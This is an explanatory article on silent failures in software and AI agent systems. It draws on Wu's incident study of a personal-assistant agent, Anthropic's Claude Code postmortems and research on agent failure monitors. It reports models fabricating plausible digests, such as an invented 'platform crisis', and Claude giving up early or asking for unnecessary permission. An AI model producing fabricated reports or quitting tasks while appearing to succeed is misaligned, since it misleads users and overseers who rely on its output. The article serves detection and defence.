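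The main drawback is computing time. If a suite takes three minutes and the program plants 400 faults, a full run takes 20 hours on one machine. Limiting the changes to the lines an agent has just edited might reduce that to 20 faults and one hour. People may also have to examine the changes that the tests miss, because some are harmless. For example, if a loop counts up from zero in steps of one, stopping when the counter is 10 or more has the same effect as stopping when it equals 10.

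Mutation testing can't detect a mistake that the code and its tests share, because it treats the current code as correct. Suppose the refund code wrongly sends the shop's order number instead of the provider's payment number, and a test requires the order number. If the mutation program happened to substitute the payment number, the test would fail, and the program would count the correct version as a fault that the suite had caught. A trial refund on the provider's test service would expose the bug.

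## Monitoring that reports health while the system is wrong

Developers can test the refund endpoint before release, but afterwards they rely on monitoring to show that it still works. They usually watch a dashboard, a page of live measurements that turns red when one crosses a limit. Most of these measurements record whether programs run and respond, and a program can do both while producing wrong output.

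### What a green dashboard measures

| Signal | What it establishes | What could still be wrong with refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Successful health check | Some part of the service answered a test request | The part that issues refunds has failed |
| Status 200 | The service classed its own response as successful | The provider sent no money |
| Exit code 0 | The program ended without signalling an error | The program did no work |
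| Short response time | Replies arrived quickly | The service skipped a step to save time |
| Low error rate | Few requests or runs ended in a recorded error | No program recorded the fault as an error |

The program that answers a health check may also be an older version of the service, or another agent's service in disguise.

Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, points out that error rates, response times and availability measure whether a system responds, not how good the response is. Bajaj separates faults that no available signal could reveal from faults that a known measurement would reveal if somebody had installed it. The refund bug is the second kind, since the provider's records show that no money moved.

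Bajaj also classified 36 publicly documented failures and found 19 of them (53%) silent, meaning that no alert fired and an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint exposed the problem. None of the four infrastructure failures was silent, which suggests that ordinary monitoring works for the faults its designers anticipated. The 53% is less informative, because five of the silent cases are evaluation failures, which Bajaj treats as silent by definition. Without them the share is 14 of 31, or 45%. The sample also includes the British Post Office's accounting system, which was not AI, and a lawyer who cited court cases that ChatGPT had invented. A second person agreed with Bajaj on the class of all 20 incidents in a sample, but that test did not cover which ones were silent.

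A fallback that keeps the dashboard green can also make a system's decisions worse. Pandey (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild*, describes a decision system that had to answer within 100 to 150 milliseconds. When its supporting services slowed down under load, it skipped some of the data and switched to a simpler model. Response times stayed within the limit and the error rate stayed low, but the decisions got worse. In another case, a customer-profile service began to time out, and the system used old or default values instead. Wrong approvals rose for one group of requests, but no failures appeared in the logs. Engineers found both problems by comparing response times with measures of decision quality. Pandey does not name the systems, and some of them rank or score items without an agent, so the cases show how this failure can happen but not how often.

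A conversation can also lose part of its history without any change in these measurements. In a case from *FailureAtlas*, two tasks served the same conversation at once. Each read the history, added a turn and saved the result, so the later save erased the other task's turn. Every request returned status 200. The developers noticed only because the model's scores on a benchmark for staying in character fell under heavy load.

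Health checks may also run too early to catch a fault. *When Startup Checks Lie* (Cai, 2026) describes an upgrade of OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents. The new version installed and restarted cleanly and passed its immediate health checks, but it performed worse in real use, so Cai returned to an earlier version.

### No errors in no runs

Suppose the shop has a nightly job that compares its refunds with the payment provider's records, and the dashboard shows how many runs failed each week. If the job never starts, the dashboard shows zero failures, just as it would after a week in which every run succeeded. Showing the percentage of runs that failed has the same problem if the dashboard displays 0% when there were no runs, although the percentage is then undefined.

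| Week | Expected runs | Actual runs | Refunds compared | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The job works | 7 | 7 | 2,100 | 0 |
| The schedule has no entry for the job | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The job runs, but its database query returns nothing | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is identical in all three weeks. Comparing expected with actual runs exposes the missing schedule entry, and counting the refunds exposes the broken query. The expected number of runs has to come from somewhere other than the schedule, because a schedule without the job would give zero.

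Wu documents a daily analysis job that was complete, with tests and an entry in the system's list of jobs, but nobody had added the line that tells the computer when to start it. The job had never run, so it left no error log. One checking program looked for only one of two possible warnings about such a mismatch. Another displayed a green tick even though the computer had rejected the new schedule.

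A vacuous check is one that passes because it tests nothing. Longshore's *Five Silent Failures in One Day* gives an example from a collection of plugins for Claude Code. An automatic check was meant to list the plugins changed in each pull request and then examine them. On the build server, the command that fetched the list returned nothing and raised no error, so the check examined no plugins and reported a pass. Two outside contributions that added plugins got through this way. The check now fails if a pull request changes the plugin folder but the list is empty.

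Longshore's deployment process had a similar fault. It connected to the server and relied on a setting there to start the deployment script. The setting was missing, so the connection closed with exit code 0 without running the script. The build page showed a successful deployment, but the server still ran the old version. In a comment on the post, Kyle Carriedo, who is developing a tool for coordinating agents, proposes that programs return "vacuous" as a third result besides success and failure.

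Zero can also stand for a value that the software failed to find. LiteLLM, which passes requests to many companies' models, looks up the model's price after each reply. According to LiteLLM's *Incident Report*, when a lookup failed, the program recorded the cost as 0. When it couldn't fetch the current price list, it used an older copy without logging a warning. For about 20 minutes, some users lost cost tracking for newer models, although the models worked normally. Recording the cost as "unknown" would have kept free requests separate from unpriced ones.

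### Eight weeks in one agent system

Wu's study gives the most detailed record of such failures in a working agent system. The system is a personal assistant that runs on one Mac, uses models from eight providers and sends messages and digests over WhatsApp and Discord. By June 2026, it had about 40 scheduled jobs, 4,286 unit tests and 827 automatic checks of its rules and settings. Wu operates it with Claude as a coding agent.

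Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, the operators recorded 22 incidents in which the system failed while every automatic indicator stayed green. Wu reports that these failures stayed silent for 13 hours to 60 days and sorts them by how the error escaped notice.

| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A. Unexpected behaviour of the operating system or another platform | 1 | A text-processing tool stopped at an invalid character and disabled a monitoring script for seven days |
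| B. Wrong assumptions about the system's design | 4 | A program looked for a file in three wrong places and ran without its filter for five days |
| C. Errors that software hid or stripped of their cause | 5 | A model provider's free quota ran out, but the user saw only "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" |
| D. Fabricated output | 4 | A digest announced a software release that had not happened |
| E. Missed operational steps and blind diagnostic tools | 8 | The daily job had no line in the schedule |

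Wu lists one full incident and six smaller events in class A, and the class A example is one of the smaller events. Wu counted at least 28 separate silent failures across the 22 incidents.

In the class C example, the software reported an error but gave the operator nothing to act on. The provider's original response included the reason for the failure. One program wrapped that response in a general 502 error, the next discarded the message body, and a third kept only "502 Bad Gateway". The evening digest failed two days in a row, and neither alert mentioned the quota.

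### Four incidents from cause to symptom

#### The invented platform crisis

A nightly job collected themes from about 290 notes and asked a model to find connections between them.

1. Text copied from a website contained half of a two-part character code. The program that was writing a request to the model stopped partway.
2. The next program rejected the incomplete request with error 400.
3. A logging function wrote the error to standard output, the channel that programs use for their results. The job read that channel and stored the error messages as if they were themes from the notes.
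4. A second model call looked for a common thread in the stored text. It produced a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", a reference to the company that hosts many AI models.
5. The system sent this analysis to the user as a routine digest.

The crisis did not exist. The operators stopped this chain by adding a single redirection operator that sent log messages to standard error, a separate channel for diagnostics. They also gave the model new instructions and added protection against malformed characters.

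Wu calls this kind of behaviour fail-plausible. In another case, the software stored a system alert in the chat history as an ordinary message from the assistant. Thirty-six minutes later, the user asked an unrelated question, and the model answered with instructions to change the Mac's security settings.

Wu regards fabricated output as specific to systems with language models and writes that the model behaved as trained in all four class D incidents. But in one of them, the model call in a weekly review job had failed, and an ordinary fallback program assembled leftover headings into something that looked like a review and recorded that a model had written it. Conventional software can therefore also produce plausible false output, though a model can turn almost any stray text into a coherent story.

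#### The 67 empty checks

A program ran the system's automatic checks by reading a short piece of code for each one from a settings file. For 67 checks, the code was stored under a different field name from the one the program expected, so the program executed an empty string instead. Executing an empty string raises no error, so all 67 checks passed, and according to Wu they did so for months.

The operators found the fault when they deliberately broke a rule to test a new check and the check still passed. In an earlier fault, the same auditing system's summary counted checks that returned "fail" but ignored those that crashed and returned "error", so it reported that every rule held even though some checks had not finished.

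#### The file that muted the assistant

After dealing with an alert, the agent wrote in a file named HEARTBEAT.md that the task was complete. The agent used the file for scratch notes, but the surrounding software reserved that name for a control file. If the file contained any text, the software prompted the model to reply with a fixed acknowledgement when nothing needed attention.

The model began to answer every message with that acknowledgement. Another part of the software removed the acknowledgement before sending each reply, because it was only an internal signal, so nothing remained to send. The user received no replies for 13 hours, although each component worked as designed. The operators then blocked the agent's file tools from writing to the control file.

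#### The tools that could not look

Backups to an external drive failed with a permission error for 60 days. The operators considered six explanations, including the drive's format, file ownership and a loose connection, but the evidence ruled out all of them. macOS restricts which programs may read certain files, and its log eventually showed that this restriction was blocking the scheduled backup.

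The same restriction had blocked several of the tools the operators used to investigate. These tools returned empty output, which the diagnostic program recorded as "normal/empty", so the operators mistook denied access for a finding that nothing was wrong. The diagnostic program now saves error messages separately and marks results where the operating system denied access.

### Trigger, amplifier and concealer

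Wu divides the causes of nearly every incident into three parts. The trigger is the event that starts it, the amplifier is the design flaw that spreads the effect, and the concealer keeps people from noticing. In the invented crisis, the trigger was the malformed character, the amplifier was the logging function that put errors among the data, and the concealer was a routine-looking digest. In the backup case, the concealer was the diagnostic tools' empty results.

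The distinction matters when choosing a repair. Removing the bad character would have fixed that night's digest, but a network error could have entered the stored themes the same way the next night. Keeping log messages separate from data would have prevented both problems. Wu reports that for every failure that recurred, only the trigger had been fixed.

In one case, a script used a Python module without importing it. The operators fixed that script, but two days later an automated editing tool put the same mistake into eight others. Each error was easy to fix, but the scripts had guards that hid it by letting the job continue after an error. As a result, all eight scripts skipped a new validation step.

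### How the failures came to light

According to Wu, a person reading the assistant's output noticed about 70% of the failures, from ordinary clues such as a shallow digest or a report that had not arrived. This supports reading the output regularly, but the figure is a rough estimate. Wu labels the shares "qualitative" and describes other ways of finding failures only with words such as "high" and "rising".

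Unit tests found almost none of the failures. Wu acknowledges that this is partly a selection effect, since a fault that a test caught would not have become a silent incident. The count of 4,286 tests is also from the end of the study, after weeks of adding guards, so fewer tests existed when the early incidents happened.

Partway through the study, Wu asked whether the automatic audits could have caught each of the first 15 incidents in advance. They would have prevented none and given a partial warning of two. In 12 cases, nobody had thought to check the relevant part of the system. Wu judged that guards added after the incidents would at least partly block the same kind of failure in 13 of the 15 cases.

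The contrast between 0 and 13 is weaker evidence than it appears. The study included incidents only if all the indicators had stayed green, so the 15 could not include an incident that the audits had prevented. The 13 are judgements about guards that the operators designed for those same incidents, not a count of later failures that the guards stopped. Wu's conclusion that audits catch repeats better than new kinds of failure is plausible, but this method would have favoured it whether or not it was true.

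Wu also finds that the longest silences came from gaps between simple components, such as a mismatch between the list of jobs and the schedule, rather than from complicated code. Some of the reported durations seem inconsistent. Wu calls the backup failure both a 60-day silence and a 60-day investigation, but the operators must have known for part of that time that something was wrong. A nine-hour outage is also shorter than the stated minimum of 13 hours.

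The study covers one computer, one human operator and eight weeks, so its percentages can't be generalized to other systems. Nobody outside the project classified the incidents, and the count leaves out failures that nobody noticed. Claude helped build the system and write the incident reports, and it drafted the manuscript under Wu's supervision. An error in Claude's account of an incident could have ended up in both the report and the study. Wu has published the incident reports and code, so others can check them.

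### Claude Code's unnoticed decline

Anthropic, which has far more resources, had similar trouble. In the spring of 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become less capable. The company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes.

| Change | Introduced | What the company's checks had shown | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lower default for how much the model reasons | 4 March | Slightly weaker results with much less waiting | Reversed on 7 April |
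| Deletion of old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March | No fault in reviews, tests or staff use | Fixed on 10 April |
| An instruction to write shorter messages | 16 April | No decline in several weeks of testing | Reversed on 20 April |

The lower default was a deliberate compromise. Anthropic had measured a small loss of quality, told users about the change and let them reverse it, so its mistake was misjudging what users wanted.

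The deletion of old reasoning is a much clearer case of silent failure. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation history so the model can see why it made each edit. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to clear the older reasoning once. Because of a bug, it kept clearing reasoning on every later turn. Claude kept working but lost the record of why it had made its choices, and users saw it forget things and repeat itself.

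The change had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change to how reasoning was displayed suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. When it later reran the automated review and gave the models access to the necessary code repositories, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

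Anthropic's evaluations had also shown no decline before it introduced the instruction to write less. A broader set later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation for both Opus 4.6 and 4.7. So the original evaluations were accurate but did not cover the affected ability.

Anthropic says that its evaluations and its staff's own use did not at first reproduce the problems users described. The company began investigating in early March but found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Its account shows differential observability, since users noticed a fault that the company's own checks missed. The account covers evaluations, tests and reviews but not operational dashboards, so it doesn't establish that a dashboard stayed green.

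#### Measurements from outside

TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* reports that Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip company AMD, analyzed more than 6,800 coding sessions. One measure was how often a script detected Claude giving up early, avoiding responsibility or asking for unnecessary permission. The count rose from zero in early March to about 10 a day. The zero is a useful baseline only if the script was already running then.

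bcherny, who introduced himself as Boris from the Claude Code team, replied that Anthropic had changed two settings that affected how long the model reasoned and had evaluated both carefully. He also pointed out that Claude Code had stopped displaying the model's reasoning. Transcripts saved on a user's computer would therefore lack it, even though the model still produced it, which could have distorted Laurenzo's analysis. If so, the analysis made the same kind of error as Wu's diagnostic tools, because it treated information it could not see as absent.

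His reply attributed the changes in behaviour to intended settings and did not mention the bug that deleted old reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported that some users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response. Both sides had part of the explanation, but only Anthropic could inspect the code and the requests. Anthropic later credited users who sent feedback or published reproducible examples with helping it find the faults.

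#### Why an average can hide a fault

Anthropic had missed a decline before. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes faults in the computers that served the company's models. The first fault began on 5 August 2025 and initially sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong type of server. On 29 August, a change in how the company distributed traffic made the problem worse, and in the worst hour the fault affected 16% of these requests.

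A company might overlook the early stage because the fault barely changes the overall success rate. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that the model normally completes 80% of tasks, but only 60% when a request goes to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, the overall rate falls by 0.16 percentage points. In a test of 1,000 tasks, chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.3 points, so the test would almost certainly miss the fault. If 16% of requests go to the wrong server, the rate falls by 3.2 points, which is easier to detect.

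Such a fault also affects users unevenly, which the average doesn't show. After one misdirected request, later requests in the same conversation were likely to reach the same wrong server, so some users had repeated trouble while others had none, and their reports seemed to contradict each other.

Anthropic gives two further reasons for the delay. Its evaluations missed the decline because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. *Model output quality* (2025), an entry on Anthropic's status page, marks the incident as resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault.

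Afterwards, Anthropic promised to evaluate quality continuously on the systems that serve users. That would help with misdirected requests, but the 2026 faults were in the Claude Code harness and did not affect the company's API, so evaluations that called the API directly would have missed them. Anthropic has since said that more of its staff will use the same version of Claude Code as customers.

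### Testing and supplementing the monitors

#### Breaking the system on purpose

Engineers can test an alarm by causing the fault it should detect, waiting for the alarm and then undoing the fault. Wu calls this sabotage validation, and it tests monitoring the way mutation testing tests a test suite. The shop's developers could remove the nightly job from the schedule on a copy of the system and see whether anyone receives a message. The test should confirm that the message reaches someone, because a check can detect the fault and still send its alert to a file nobody reads.

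The direct evidence for this method comes only from Wu's system, where it exposed the 67 empty checks, as well as checks that searched the code for a phrase and found it in their own text. In a separate exercise, the operators tried 16 ways of damaging the system, ten that repeated known incidents and six that probed suspected weaknesses. The guards caught all 16 only after the operators had added new guards in response to earlier attempts.

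A planted fault tests only for a danger that someone has thought of, and in 12 of the 15 incidents Wu reviewed, nobody had thought of the relevant danger. Planting faults in a live system can also harm users, so a team needs a safe copy of the system or a fault it can reverse immediately.

#### Comparing the plan with what is running

After the missing schedule entry, Wu's operators wrote a program that compares the list of jobs with the computer's actual schedule, and does the same for services and model providers. It can correct differences automatically, but only after a trial stage and a week without differences. For the refund service, a similar program would report that the nightly job on the shop's list is missing from the schedule, but it would miss a job that nobody had put on the list.

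Automatic correction also caused failures. An audit that should only have checked the schedule also changed it, and the same duplicate entry appeared three times before the operators barred audits from making changes. Wu reports that no type of failure recurred after the operators had written an automatic scanner for it, but the study lasted only eight weeks.

#### Alarms that survive the failure

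A nine-hour outage of the assistant's messaging gateway should have set off three alarms. A quiet-hours filter blocked notifications on both channels, including the emergency one. Another program logged a warning but sent no alert, and a restart script reported success without checking that the gateway worked. Alerts about the gateway now bypass it.

The monitoring script that had been dead for seven days now updates a file at regular intervals, and an independent job raises an alarm if the file is too old. Both programs could still stop together if they share a computer, and the monitor could keep updating the file after its checks have stopped working. Wu gives no measurements of how much these changes helped.

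#### Keeping errors out of the model's input

Fabricated digests need to be prevented earlier in the process, because a monitor that looks only for errors won't flag a well-written false report. Wu's system now keeps diagnostics out of data, removes alerts from the chat history and labels the source of the information it gives to a model. The operators also added instructions not to invent information to every job that calls a model. In one job, unsupported claims of the targeted types fell by 53 to 92%. There was no comparison group, so other changes may have contributed.

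#### Reading a sample of the output

Wu's operator spends 30 minutes a week using the assistant as an ordinary user would, without writing any code. The review covers unnecessary alerts, delays, the amount of useful information and the quality of replies. Wu says the review kept finding more than the automatic checks did, but that this operator may be unusually attentive.

Reading outputs is more likely to reveal a fault that affects many of them. One message was enough to reveal that HEARTBEAT.md had muted the assistant. If a fault affects 0.8% of outputs, like Anthropic's first routing error, a person who reads 50 at random has about a 33% chance of seeing an affected one (1 − 0.992⁵⁰). The reader must also recognise the fault, and someone who knows little about Hugging Face might accept the invented crisis unless they checked the notes behind it.

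Language models can read more than people can. Wu's system uses one to criticise the previous day's output, and it found a fabrication and two faults in its own program. It also wrongly reported that a message was cut off, because it had seen only a sample of the text. The operators therefore test the model like any other part of the system.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested monitors for agents that stop before finishing a task and give a fluent answer without raising an error. Much of these monitors' reported success comes from simple patterns, such as failed runs being longer. Monitors based on a model's internal state did better than run length or text similarity on an agent benchmark, but many of their alarms were false when failures were rare. Naagarajan and Streif advise using them to choose which runs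 people should review first.

Suppose 10 of every 1,000 runs fail silently, and a monitor flags nine of them and 5% of the successful runs. About 50 of the 59 flagged runs will be false alarms, which is too many to justify waking an engineer at night. But a person who reads the flagged runs will see nine failures, whereas 59 runs chosen at random would contain fewer than one on average.
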